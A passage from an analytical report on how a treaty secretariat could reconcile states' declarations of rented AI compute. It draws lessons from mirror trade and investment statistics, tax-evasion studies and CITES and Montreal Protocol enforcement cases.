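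The $20.6 billion also includes mark-ups. When an American wholesaler buys Chinese phones for $100 each and sells them to Canada for $130, Canada's import value includes the extra $30, which never appeared in any Chinese export record. Subtracting the whole $130 corrects for both the wrong destination and the mark-up but doesn't show how much each contributed. Causes can also overlap. A phone that travels through the United States over the New Year arrives both indirectly and late, so an analyst who subtracts it under both headings removes it twice.

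Adjustments can even overshoot. In the other direction, China recorded $18.3 billion of imports from Canada, and Canada recorded $15.8 billion of exports to China. After the adjustments, Canada's figure was higher, at $15.2 billion compared with China's $13.6 billion.

Individual products vary even more. Canada recorded $548 million of light vehicle exports to China, while China recorded $6 million of imports. Nearly all of these vehicles were foreign ones that Canada had re-exported, and accounting for them reduced the gap to $1 million. For video game consoles, the same kind of adjustment widened the gap from $304 million to $590 million. Canada had recorded $500 million of imports against China's $804 million of exports, and removing the $286 million of consoles that had come through other countries lowered Canada's figure to $214 million. For durum wheat, China recorded $213 million of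 imports and Canada recorded no exports, and freight costs explained only $9 million of the difference. The UN procedure has no further adjustments to make at this point, so the statisticians have to look at the records of individual companies.

The working group also compared trade in services, which is closer to compute than trade in goods is because it does not pass through customs. China recorded $23.7 billion of spending by Chinese travellers in Canada in 2016, while Canada recorded $1.5 billion. China's figure came largely from bank and card payments, and Canada's from a traveller survey and border counts. US data suggested that Canada's figure was too low, because the United States received about five times as many Chinese visitors as Canada but recorded twenty times as much spending. Statistics Canada was already reviewing its method and expected to revise the figure upwards. A comparison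 with a similar renting state could also show which of two compute declarations is doubtful, though it could not supply the correct number.

### Investment totals that agree while the pairs do not

Reconciling states' records only pair by pair, or only across the whole table, can miss problems that the other check would reveal. *Asymmetries in the Coordinated Direct Investment Survey*, an IMF working paper by Angulo and Hierro (2017), compares investment records at three levels: the whole world, each economy against all its partners combined, and each pair of economies.

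At the end of 2015, economies worldwide reported $28.4 trillion of incoming direct investment and $28.2 trillion of outgoing direct investment. The difference was only 0.6 percent, but this was partly luck, since 107 economies had reported incoming investment and only 73 had reported outgoing investment. Equity (ownership stakes) was about $2.1 trillion higher in the outgoing records, while debt was about $1.5 trillion higher in the incoming ones, and these gaps largely cancelled out.

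Mainland China reported $2.6 trillion of incoming investment, but its partners together reported investing only $1.1 trillion there. Hong Kong accounts for 44 percent of the difference, because it recorded about half as much investment in the mainland as the mainland recorded from Hong Kong. Another 41 percent comes from partners, such as the British Virgin Islands, that filed no outward figures.

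Figures for individual pairs of countries can be much further apart. Luxembourg reported $1,011 billion of investment in the United States, while the United States recorded $328 billion from Luxembourg. But American and Japanese figures for Japanese investment in the United States differed by less than half a percent. Angulo and Hierro suggest that some figures may match this closely because some economies adjust their own estimates to their partners' data. If so, the match is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

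World totals can agree even when the figures for pairs of countries conflict, because naming the wrong partner moves an amount within the table without changing the sum. Suppose a German company invests $100 million in a Spanish factory through a Dutch holding company. The IMF asks states to report the immediate investor, which is Dutch, but some report the ultimate investor, which is German. If the Netherlands reports $100 million invested in Spain and Spain reports $100 million from Germany, Spain's total is right, but the Dutch-Spanish pair has a gap of $100 million and the German-Spanish pair has an equal gap in the opposite direction.

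The world totals in this example would also agree, at $200 million, although the factory received only $100 million. The money is counted once when it enters the Netherlands and again when it enters Spain. This double counting matters most in places that investment mainly passes through. In Luxembourg in 2015, 93 percent of incoming direct investment went to special purpose entities, companies that often do little more than hold and pass on funds.

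Angulo and Hierro identify seven main causes of discrepancies. Most have a likely counterpart in compute, but the entries in the right-hand column below are inferred from the rental arrangements described earlier, and no one has measured them.

| Cause | How it creates a gap in investment records | Likely counterpart in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sister companies | Both states treat a loan between two companies with the same foreign parent as incoming investment | Unlikely, because the location of the chips shows which state is the host |
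| Coverage | One state leaves out shell companies, property or some private firms | Different size thresholds, or customers missing from a survey |
| Counterpart | One state names the immediate investor, the other the ultimate one | One state names the reseller, the other the final customer |
| Unallocated or confidential amounts | A state reports an amount without naming the partner | A renting state does not know where its firms' chips are |
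| Valuation and other methods | One state uses market values, the other the original purchase price | Available against used chip-hours, or different chip ratings |
| Sources and estimates | One state surveys firms, the other adds up past transactions | Provider's logs against customer's invoices |
| Test for direct investment | States apply different tests of whether two firms are related | Different tests of which group a joint venture belongs to |

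Some of these causes are easy to correct. Suppose a company in state A lends $80 million to a sister company in state B, and their parent is in state C. State B records $80 million of inward investment. Under the IMF's rules, state A records −$80 million of inward investment instead of $80 million of outward investment. Comparing A's outward figure with B's inward figure shows a gap of $80 million, but the gap disappears if each state first subtracts its inward figure from its outward one. The same calculation reduces a gap of $187 billion between Luxembourg and the Netherlands to $1.2 billion.

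Differences in valuation are harder to adjust for. The United States values equity at its historic cost, roughly the price at the time of purchase, while many of its partners use current values. For 22 economies with complete data, the United States recorded $2.1 trillion of incoming equity in 2015 and the partners recorded $3.1 trillion. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing when each investor bought its shares and what they are worth now.

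For gaps like these, Angulo and Hierro recommend comparing the records of individual companies, as the UN procedure does in its last step. European statisticians exchange these records for investment statistics, much as they do for trade statistics. Elsewhere, secrecy laws often prevent such exchanges, so states can compare only their methods and totals.

### Re-exports and resellers

Resellers would probably cause the largest innocent discrepancies in compute statistics, because they combine the problems of consignment and of immediate counterparts. The closest equivalent in trade is the re-export, a good that a country imports and then exports again without significant processing. Re-exports make up about 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports. According to the OECD, they also caused the semiconductor gap between the United States and Mexico mentioned earlier. When the United States re-exported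 foreign chips to Mexico, it recorded them as its own exports, while Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries that made them.

Only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20 percent also report the origin. The OECD therefore corrects its trade table in three ways, depending on what each country reports. If a country reports the value, origin and destination, the OECD assigns the goods to the country that produced them. If the origin is missing, it infers the most likely source from other trade flows. If the country reports no re-exports, the OECD looks for gaps of similar size in related pairs of countries, such as a shortfall between producer and buyer that matches an excess between producer and hub. It identified about $905 billion of re-exports for 2024, or 4 percent of world exports, up from 1.5 percent in 1995. Part of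 that increase may come from better data.

The same kind of pattern pointed to T's reseller in the three-state example. The OECD needs only a plausible source, because its table is an estimate for researchers and does not replace official figures, but a secretariat needs to see the contracts before it changes a state's account.

A customer that rents through a reseller may also not know which state is the host. The British government's *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023) describes a French company that orders goods from a British one, which has a German supplier deliver them directly to France. The French company may declare the goods as coming from Britain because the invoice did. A firm in R that pays a reseller in T could make the same mistake by declaring T as the host.

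With AI models, it can even be unclear who the customer is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the chips they use for this could count as the cloud company's compute or the developer's. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute the leading AI developers use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns these chips according to the companies' accounts. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so its total includes the chips. OpenAI did not pay for them and booked only a fifth of the revenue before 2026, so its total leaves them out. The choice could change a developer's total by roughly 10 to 25 percent. If the cloud company and the developer belonged to different states, both states might claim the chips, or neither might.

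### Thresholds, idle chips and conversions

Even if two states use the same reporting threshold, only one of them may record a given transaction. *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* gives the example of a large multinational that sells to a small foreign firm. The seller's total trade is above the threshold and the buyer's is below it, so only the seller reports. Similarly, a compute provider with thousands of chips would report every customer, while the government of a start-up that rents 300 of them might never ask it to report the rental.

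A firm's past rentals can also cause a mismatch. Under the European survey that the same guidance describes, a trader that exceeds the threshold once must keep reporting for the rest of that year and all of the next. If only the renting state had this rule, a customer that cut its rental from 1,000 chips to 500 could stay on that state's list of large rentals for over a year after the host had moved it to the combined line for small ones. The individual entries would no longer match, but the two states' totals would, as long as both included the combined line.

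Even after both governments have agreed to declare available chip-hours, a company may misread the form and report only the hours it used, not all the hours it reserved. The mistake is easy to recognise if the company makes it every quarter, because its figures will always be too low, although not always by the same percentage.

States can disagree about how to convert chips into a common unit. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with the H100's. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s in early 2024, which equal only about 21,000 H100s by this measure. A state that entered the number of H20s in a column meant for H100-equivalents would overstate their capacity almost sevenfold.

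Even a correct conversion depends on what it is meant to measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the 8-bit capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 2.6-fold within a year, but their capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. If two states started with equal figures and one followed each measure, their figures would differ by a factor of nearly 1.8 a year later, or by 28 percent of the sum of the two records. States can avoid this by declaring only the chip model and the chip-hours, as proposed earlier.

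### Why timing matters more for compute

A delay that hardly affects trade statistics could be one of the largest causes of discrepancies in compute, because compute is growing so fast. If one record runs behind the other while the quantity keeps doubling, the late record is always too low:

share missing from the late record = 1 − 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If rented capacity grows at the same rate and one state's figures are three months late, the missing share is 1 − 2^(−3/9), or about 21 percent. If the host declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example, a renting state whose figures are three months late but otherwise accurate would declare about 79,400. Dividing the gap by the sum of the two figures, rather than by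 the host's figure, would give 11.5 percent.

Applying this growth rate to rentals is an assumption, because the estimate covers new chips sold worldwide, not installed chips or cross-border rentals. But other figures suggest the assumption is reasonable. The 2.6-fold growth in total capacity gives almost the same result for a three-month lag. OpenAI, which rents its chips from cloud companies, increased its computing power about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. At that rate, a three-month lag leaves out 29 percent.

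| Growth of the quantity | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Doubling every nine months | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| Fourfold a year | 11% | 29% | 50% |

A lag of three months is quite possible if one state counts from the contract date and the other from first use. A customer may sign for chips that have not arrived, and the provider then has to install, connect and test them. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale, with a median of about one quarter. This assumption is about sales, but a customer who rents newly bought chips waits for the same installation.

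The size of the gap also depends on the unit of measurement. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by about 65 percent, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster. A state whose record of these shipments ran one quarter late would miss 39 percent of the chips but half of the computing power.

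Counting only the hours when chips were available during the period, as proposed earlier, would remove most of these gaps. But this works only if both states know when the chips became available. The provider has that date in its logs, but a customer that starts work weeks later may not have recorded it.

Unlike most other causes, timing can also be tested against the renting state's next declaration. Chips missing from the current declaration because the state counts late should appear in the next one. If they do not, the secretariat should look for another cause.

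### Breaking down the 14,000-chip discrepancy

In the invented example, host H declares 40,000 chips rented to firms from state R, and R declares 26,000 rented directly from H. That example assumed for simplicity that every chip ran for the whole quarter. Without this assumption, the figures are full-quarter equivalents, so two chips available for half the quarter count as one. Suppose the secretariat has asked both states for documents and found the following:

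| Cause | Chips explained | Discrepancy left | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 14,000 | The two declarations |
| Rental through a reseller in T | 9,000 | 5,000 | Contracts from H's provider to the reseller and from the reseller to R's firms, with the same chips and dates |
| Different starting dates | 2,500 | 2,500 | Provider's log of when the chips became available, and their appearance in R's next declaration |
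| Reserved but idle chips | 1,500 | 1,000 | Contract or invoice for the full reservation, and the customer's record of its use |
| Unexplained | | 1,000 | |

The 9,000 chips are the easiest to confirm. R has already declared them, but as a rental from T, and H's rows list T's reseller as the intermediary. The secretariat still needs both contracts, because the reseller may have supplied R's 9,000 chips from another data centre. If the contracts match, R's figure for H rises from 26,000 to 35,000, and T has to stop counting the chips as its own use.

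The timing difference comes from a contract for 5,000 chips that began on 1 January. H counted the chips from that date, but R counted them from the middle of February, when its firm first ran a program on them. H's figure therefore included them for the whole quarter and R's for half of it, a difference of 2,500. The provider's log should show when it handed over the chips; an email in which the customer recalls starting "some time in February" would not be enough. R's next declaration should include all 5,000 for the full quarter.

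The idle chips come from a customer that reserved 3,750 chips and used them 60 percent of the time, so it reported 2,250 to R and left out the equivalent of 1,500. The contract and invoices should show that it paid for all 3,750, and its own records should show the lower use. A general estimate that customers leave 40 percent of their chips idle would not justify deducting the 1,500, because this customer might have used nearly all of its chips.

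Even when a difference has an innocent explanation, the states still have to work out whose figure is wrong, and the correction can show that one of them has exceeded its cap. The agreed definition counts idle chips as available, so R has to add the 1,500. Either state could be wrong about the 2,500. If the provider was still testing the chips until mid-February, they were not yet available and H has declared too much. R's corrected rentals from H are then 36,500. Adding the 50,000 chips on its own territory brings R's total to 86,500, which is below the 88,000-chip cap in the earlier example. But if the chips were ready on 1 January and the customer was slow to start, R has declared too little. Its rentals rise to 39,000 and its total to 89,000, which is over the cap.

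The secretariat must also avoid deducting the same chips twice. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 late-starting chips were part of the reseller's contract, and R had already declared them in full as a rental from T. Those chips account for 1,000 of the 2,500 in the timing adjustment, so the reseller and timing adjustments would overlap by 1,000. The three causes would then explain 12,000 chips instead of 13,000, and the unexplained part would double to 2,000. The common contract code proposed earlier would help because the secretariat could list each contract once and assign each missing chip-hour to a single cause.

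### Leaving the rest unexplained

An analyst who is determined to eliminate the discrepancy can usually find assumptions that do so. If nobody had kept a usage log for the 3,750 reserved chips, the analyst could assume that the customer used them a third of the time instead of 60 percent. The deduction for idle chips would rise from 1,500 to 2,500, which would account for the last 1,000 chips in the discrepancy. A third is not an absurd rate, so the assumption might go unquestioned, even though the analyst chose it only because it closes the gap.

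The Canada-China study's treatment of game consoles shows how to avoid this. The statisticians applied the same adjustment to consoles as to phones, and published the result even though it widened the gap. The secretariat should likewise decide which causes it will consider, and how it will measure them, before it sees their effect on a particular pair. If it corrects for late starts when doing so reduces a discrepancy, it must also correct for them when doing so increases it.

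A discrepancy can have several plausible causes without anyone knowing how much each contributes. Epoch AI found one in its estimates for 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, but had about 75 percent as much data-centre power at the end of it. Much of Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or use more power for the same work, or the two figures may follow different accounting methods. The power figure also comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Each of these could account for part of the difference, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much, and it treats the power estimate as more uncertain for that reason. A secretariat in this position should list the causes as possible and not subtract anything from the discrepancy to account for them.

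When the evidence supports a deduction but not an exact amount, the secretariat should give a range. If it could use the provider's log to date the handover of the 5,000 chips only to within ten days either way, the timing deduction could be about 560 chips higher or lower, since 5,000 × 10 ÷ 90 is 556. The residual discrepancy would then be between roughly 440 and 1,560 chips.

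## Detecting rentals that a state conceals

In the invented example, documents accounted for 13,000 of the 14,000 chips missing from R's declaration, leaving about 1,000 unexplained. R may have made another mistake, or it may be hiding a rental. The discrepancy would look the same either way, so the secretariat needs other evidence. It can ask who would gain from a false figure, and check whether the discrepancies across many pairs follow a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

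### Who gains from a false figure

Suppose that rented chips count toward the renting state's cap. R then gains by understating what its firms rent. H gains by overstating it, because each chip that H declares as rented out comes off H's own account. If neither state makes mistakes and each lies only when it helps, the true number lies between their figures:

renting state's figure ≤ true rental ≤ host's figure

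If the host state H and the renting state R both declare 40,000 chips, the true number must be 40,000. Their agreement is good evidence because their interests are opposed. R has accepted a figure that counts against it, and H has claimed no more than R admits.

If chips count toward the state where they are located, the incentives reverse. H gains by leaving chips out of its declaration, and R has no reason to hide a rental. R might invent a rental, because if it had undeclared chips at home, it could attribute its firms' computing to a data centre abroad.

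The two states' interests conflict only if the host needs to subtract the chips it rents out to stay under its cap. A host with 20,000 chips and a cap of 75,000 gains nothing by subtracting them, and it might lose a customer who values secrecy if it declares the rental. If the renting state wants to stay under its own cap, both governments benefit from not declaring the rental, and the discrepancy is zero. When the host is far below its cap, matching declarations are therefore weaker evidence that neither state is concealing a rental.

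The table shows what the secretariat would see in several cases. In each case, R's firms really rent 10,000 chips in H, and the chips count toward R's cap. T is a third state.

| Case | H declares | R declares | Discrepancy | Can the comparison show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R leaves the rental out | 10,000 to R | 0 | 10,000 between H and R | Yes |
| H adds 4,000 chips that it uses itself | 14,000 to R | 10,000 | 4,000 between H and R | Yes, but R could equally have hidden 4,000 |
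| H and R both leave the rental out | 0 | 0 | None | No |
| H is outside the agreement | Nothing filed | 0 | Cannot be calculated | No |
| H names a shell company in T, and T declares nothing | 10,000 to T | 0 | 10,000 between H and T | Partly, because R does not appear |
| H names a shell company in T, and T accepts it as its own | 10,000 to T | 0 | None | No |

In the last case, T declares 10,000 chips rented from H, so every pair matches and the accounts add up. T would have reason to question the entry only if those chips brought it close to its own cap. When the host is outside the agreement, chip makers' sales records might show how many chips it received, but not who rents them.

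A gap between the two states' figures does not show who lied. A firm may hide a rental from its own government, which then files a false figure in good faith. The rental counts as concealed here only if a state knew about it.

To find a rental that both states have left out of their declarations, the secretariat needs a measurement that neither supplied. Wildlife trade shows how much such a measurement can reveal. Members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) must issue permits for trade in listed species and report that trade. *International trade regulations take a limited bite* compares these reports with the shark fins on sale in Hong Kong, the world's largest market for them. The researchers tested the DNA of more than 16,000 fins collected between 2015 and 2021, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society. One of the researchers, Demian Chapman, puts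 oceanic whitetip fins at 70 times the level in CITES records and hammerhead fins at 10 times. Mote Marine Laboratory, which led the study, reports that 81 percent of the countries that export shark fins had never reported any trade in these species.

The market samples could also support the official records. States reported no exports of porbeagle fins after CITES listed the species, and porbeagles did disappear from the Hong Kong market. A physical count of chips would serve the same purpose for compute.

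### Missing imports in China

Economists have tested whether cheating leaves a trace in mirror statistics. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of its exports to China in 1998 with China's records of its imports from Hong Kong, for 1,663 products. Importers paid a tariff and value-added tax on what they declared to Chinese customs. If they were cheating, more of the trade should be missing from China's records where the tax was higher. Fisman and Wei therefore estimated this equation:

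log(Hong Kong's exports) − log(China's imports) = a + b × tax rate + error

They found that b was about 2.9, so each additional percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent larger. For example, if China recorded the full $100 of one product, it would record about $75 of every $100 of a product taxed ten points more heavily.

Several further results make evasion the most likely explanation. For products that were fully exempt from tariffs, higher rates had no effect on the gap. For other products, the gap was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, as one would expect if importers were passing off heavily taxed goods as lightly taxed ones. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this mislabelling, they found no evidence that importers understated the total quantity of goods, so many of the goods missing from one category in China's records had apparently been recorded under another.

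A firm could mislabel chips in the same way, for example by reporting H100s as slower A100s. The total number of chips would match, but R would declare too few H100s and too many A100s. This is a good reason to compare declarations separately for each chip model, as proposed earlier.

The size of the gap would have been a poor guide to evasion. On average, China recorded more imports of a product from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exporting, apparently because Chinese customs had attributed some goods to Hong Kong that had only passed through it. Anyone looking for a general shortfall would therefore have found nothing missing. Fisman and Wei found evidence of evasion only when they compared products with different tax rates. This comparison worked because the misattributed goods paid the same tax as the others, so importers gained nothing from the misattribution.

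For compute, the incentive to cheat comes from the cap rather than a tax. The secretariat could test whether a renting state's declarations fall further below its hosts' as it approaches its cap. It would have to measure the distance from the cap using the hosts' figures, because a state that hides rentals also understates its own total. The effect might appear only close to the cap. In China, taxes had little effect on the gap at low rates and a much stronger effect above the median rate of 34 percent.

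The method would be hard to copy for compute. Fisman and Wei's data were so noisy that, even after they averaged the gaps at each of 42 tax rates, the tax rate explained only about a quarter of the variation. They could show that evasion was common among heavily taxed goods, but not which shipments were fraudulent. A compute table might contain only a few dozen pairs of states with large rentals, far too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

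The traders who cheated in this study were also deceiving their own government, while Hong Kong's exporters did not owe the tax. A government that wants to deceive a treaty partner can order its firms, statistical office and customs service to give consistent answers. The Chinese evidence is therefore more relevant to rentals that firms hide than to those that governments hide.

### How customs offices have used mirror data

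Customs offices have used the same comparison to decide which goods to inspect. *How helpful are mirror statistics for Customs reform?*, by Grigoriou, Kalizinje and Raballand, reviews about a decade of this work. In studies of several African countries, fewer than ten products had large gaps, and the gaps were strongly correlated with high tariffs. The products were much the same across these countries, including cooking oil, sugar, clothes, phones and cement, and customs officers usually considered them risky already.

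In Cameroon, the customs service tightened controls on some of the goods identified in the comparison, and the gaps for those goods shrank. This change is better evidence than the original gaps, because a gap caused by different definitions would not normally shrink when officers open more containers. In Tunisia, researchers found that recorded imports from Libya and Algeria were on average a third of what those countries recorded as exports, and surveys at the border confirmed large undervaluation. Italy used mirror data to look for undervalued textiles arriving from East Asia through Naples. The average declared value of textile imports rose nearly fourfold between 2003 and 2012, although changes in prices or in the mix of goods may have contributed.

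Grigoriou and colleagues are enthusiastic about the method, and some of them worked on the studies they review. They do not report how many of the flagged goods involved fraud, the figure a secretariat would most want. They stress that a gap does not prove fraud and that investigators should confirm any suspicion with surveys and information from tax offices, banks and company registers. Customs offices cannot run the comparison in real time because exporters' figures arrive late.

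Mirror data are also harder to use between neighbouring developing countries, where smuggling is easiest, because goods that cross a land border unrecorded may be missing from both countries' records. Comparing declarations of AI compute would have the same weakness if the host state and the renting state both preferred to keep a rental secret.

Newer work is more cautious about motives. Pudasaini (2025), in *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries Between Nepal and India*, found that Nepal's recorded imports from India exceeded India's recorded exports by only 4.2 percent over eight years, but for one category of clothing the excess was 61 percent of Nepal's figure. The import gaps were concentrated in textiles and in goods with medium rather than the highest duties, which does not fit a simple account of tax evasion. Pudasaini, who works for Nepal's customs service, lists false invoices as one likely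 cause, alongside valuation, classification and informal trade.

### The dispute over South African gold

An investigator who treats every large gap as fraud can do damage. In July 2016 the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) published a study of commodity exports from five developing countries. The study compared South Africa's recorded gold exports with its partners' recorded imports and put the under-invoicing between 2000 and 2014 at $78.2 billion. It called this "a case of pure smuggling of gold out of the country", according to Eunomix's *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2017).

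Most of the gold was in South Africa's own statistics. Until 2011 the country classified most of its gold exports as monetary gold, the kind that central banks hold as reserves, while its partners recorded the same gold as ordinary goods. *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering* (Forstater, 2017) explains that the UN trade database therefore included the imports but not most of the exports. From 2011 the database included the exports, but without a country of destination.

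In December 2016 UNCTAD reduced its estimate to about $57 billion by leaving out the years after 2010. Using other official South African data, Eunomix found a gap of only $9.8 billion. The country's Chamber of Mines, which had an obvious interest in the result, commissioned the Eunomix review, but the review's main correction relies on public, official export figures. Some of the remaining gap may be gold from other countries that South African firms refined and buyers recorded as South African.

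In its reply to the first critics, UNCTAD defended its data and method, and said that it used the word "misinvoicing" without blaming anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the reference to smuggling. It had a stronger case when it asked why South Africa did not record where its gold went, since nobody can match an export with no recorded destination. In 2017 it said that it stood by the study.

An intermediary can easily reverse the result, as the study's treatment of Zambian copper shows. Zambia recorded large exports to Switzerland because Swiss firms traded the copper, although hardly any of it arrived there. The first version of the study found that exporters had overstated Zambia's copper exports by $17.3 billion. The revised version, which left out Switzerland, found that they had understated them by $14.5 billion. Forstater points out that when copper that Zambia records as going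 to Switzerland ends up in Germany, it creates two opposite gaps, and removing only one of them makes an ordinary sale look like fraud.

Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group that uses similar methods, later changed its approach for South Africa and Zambia. Forstater's *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Misinvoicing* (2017) reports that the group's estimate for South Africa fell from an average of $21 billion a year to $7 billion, and for Zambia from $3 billion to $160 million.

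A compute secretariat could make the same mistake with a reseller's state, so it should compare all three declarations before it questions anyone. Above all, it should not infer intent from the size of the gap. A single difference in classification explained most of this gold discrepancy, although defenders of the gold estimate argued that the discrepancies were too large to come from differences in method.

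### Confirmed cases under two treaties

Mismatched records have also helped to confirm illegal trade. In late 2010 the CITES secretariat learned of increasingly regular exports of chimpanzees from Guinea, with permits that described the animals as bred in captivity. For 2010 alone, China declared imports of 61 chimpanzees and 10 gorillas from Guinea, according to a campaigner's article, *The CITES Secretariat and the epitome of double standards* (2016).

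Officials from the CITES Secretariat visited Guinea in September 2011 and asked for every permit issued since 2009. Guinea handed over 126 export permits, none of them for chimpanzees or gorillas, according to the Secretariat's *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (2014). The Secretariat also established that Guinea had no commercial breeding of listed species, so the permits behind China's imports had to be fraudulent. In 2013 CITES recommended that its members suspend all commercial trade in listed species with Guinea. The Secretariat's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2019) reports that the main people responsible for the fraud later served prison sentences. They included the former head of the office that issued the permits, who was later pardoned, according to allAfrica.

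The comparison showed that the problem lay in Guinea's permit office. It did not uncover the trade by itself, because the secretariat was suspicious before it found that the permits were missing. China's record was useful because China regarded the imports as legal and had no reason to hide them.

China also said that it had asked Guinea to confirm each permit in writing and that Guinea had always done so, but the confirmations came from the authority whose head went to prison for selling permits. If H doubted a customer's papers and asked the ministry in R that was hiding the rental to confirm them, the answer would be equally worthless.

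The Montreal Protocol, which controls gases that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, gives a better idea of how often data comparisons uncover illegal trade. By April 2026 its members had reported 1,107 cases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026). Random checks uncovered 253, document inspections 188 and physical inspections 157. Analysing data for discrepancies uncovered five, which is less than 1 percent of the total even after excluding the 397 cases where the method was unclear.

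These figures don't show how many cases a systematic comparison would find, because customs officers do most of the searching and find the cases that come up in their routine work. They are still discouraging for compute, because customs officers can't find a rental by inspecting cargo.

Another case was found through informal prior informed consent (iPIC), a voluntary system in which exporting and importing states check a shipment before it leaves. UNEP OzonAction, the UN programme that helps states carry out the protocol, says that 112 countries and the European Union use it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, Georgian and Armenian officials compared the papers for a refrigerant shipment to Armenia and found that the importer had no quota and had never applied for a licence. The company then applied, and Armenia confirmed the new licence in February 2024. The shipment had been unauthorised,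 but it is unclear whether the company meant to break the rules.

A host state could similarly ask the renting state to confirm a large customer before the rental begins. A government that had confirmed the customer could not later deny knowing about the contract. The request should leave out the chip-hours so the two declarations stay independent.

### Why most flagged pairs would be innocent

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when concealment is rare. As an invented example, suppose the secretariat compares 200 pairs of states, 4 of which involve a concealed rental, and its test flags 70 percent of the pairs with concealment and 20 percent of those without. The test would then flag about 3 pairs with concealment and about 39 without.

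| | Concealed rental | No concealed rental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.8 | 39.2 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 1.2 | 156.8 | 158 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

On average the secretariat would flag 42 pairs, of which 2.8, or about 7 percent, would involve concealment. If it publicly accused every flagged pair, it would be wrong about 14 times out of 15.

The 70 percent is also a high estimate, because it holds only if every concealed rental leaves a gap. If both governments had agreed to stay silent in two of the four cases, the comparison could find only the other two, and would catch 1.4 of them on average.

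Honest records often disagree even when they are easy to check, so a false-alarm rate of 20 percent may not be unusually high. In Uganda, both the seller and the buyer report each sale for value-added tax. Almunia, Hjort and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic or Confused Firms?* that the two sides reported different amounts 79 percent of the time. Most firms misreported in ways that lowered their tax, but an estimated 25 percent misreported in ways that raised it, presumably by mistake.

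The Ugandan result suggests checking whether a discrepancy favours the state that might have caused it. If R declares more rented chips than H does, R is probably not hiding a rental from H. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, setting aside such pairs would remove half the false alarms and leave 22.4 flagged pairs, one in eight of them real. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the most common innocent causes, such as late starts and unreported idle chips, lower the renting state's figure, just as concealment does.

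The secretariat would gain more by concentrating on states with a reason to cheat. Suppose that three of the four concealed rentals are among 20 pairs in which the renting state is close to its cap. The same test would flag 2.1 real cases and 3.4 false ones, so a flagged pair would have a 38 percent chance of being a concealed rental. That would justify asking for documents, but not making an accusation. The secretariat could find the fourth case only if it also examined some of the other pairs.

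### Patterns that justify a closer look

A large rental that one state describes in detail and the other does not mention is more suspicious than a discrepancy of the same size between two entries that differ by 10 percent, because late starts and idle chips rarely explain a whole missing contract. Customs researchers call the equivalent in trade an orphan import. Grigoriou and colleagues cite a study of 7 million observations in which variables such as average tariffs correctly predicted up to 68 percent of orphan imports, so these cases are not purely random.

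Resellers and different size thresholds can also leave an entry without a counterpart, so the secretariat should rule those out first. It should then ask whether the state that filed the entry had a reason to invent it. An entry from a host far below its cap is especially credible, because the host gains nothing by declaring the rental. A host at its cap may have declared chips it uses itself as rented out.

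A discrepancy that appears when a rule changes is also worth investigating. Fisman and Wei describe how China removed an incentive to mislabel furniture. In 1996, taxes on similar kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap between the two records was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform rates in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3 percent.

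For compute, the secretariat could compare states that a new cap affects with states that it does not:

suspicious change = change in the gap for states near the cap − change in the gap for other states

In a hypothetical example, the states near the cap declared 6 percent less than their hosts before the cap took effect and 20 percent less a year later. For the other states, the gap grew from 6 to 9 percent. The gap therefore grew by 11 percentage points more for the states near the cap (14 points compared with 3), and general changes in reporting do not explain that difference. This calculation requires figures from before the cap, so states should start filing declarations at least a year before any cap applies.

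Statistical offices sometimes change their methods around the time governments change their rules. According to Forstater, Britain reclassified its trade in monetary gold in 2011, which raised its recorded imports from outside the EU by 10 percent although no more goods had arrived. Before drawing conclusions from a sudden change in the figures, the secretariat should therefore ask both states whether they have changed their forms, surveys or definitions.

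If rentals through an intermediary state grow rapidly, firms may be using it to get around a limit. The consultancy Oxera found a similar pattern in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that the EU restricts with quotas. China recorded more exports to the EU than the EU recorded as imports, a gap equivalent to several million tonnes of carbon dioxide. When the EU tightened its quota in 2018, imports into neighbouring countries grew faster than imports into the EU itself. Oxera suggests that smugglers may have brought some of the gas into the EU from those countries, but higher demand there could also explain part of the increase.

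Suppose R reaches its cap and T's rentals from H then rise from 9,000 chips to 30,000 in one quarter. T's reseller may have found new customers in other states, in which case those states should declare about 21,000 more chips rented from T. If neither they nor R declare the increase, and T has few AI companies of its own, the secretariat has good reason to ask who is using the chips.

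## Setting a tolerance for discrepancies
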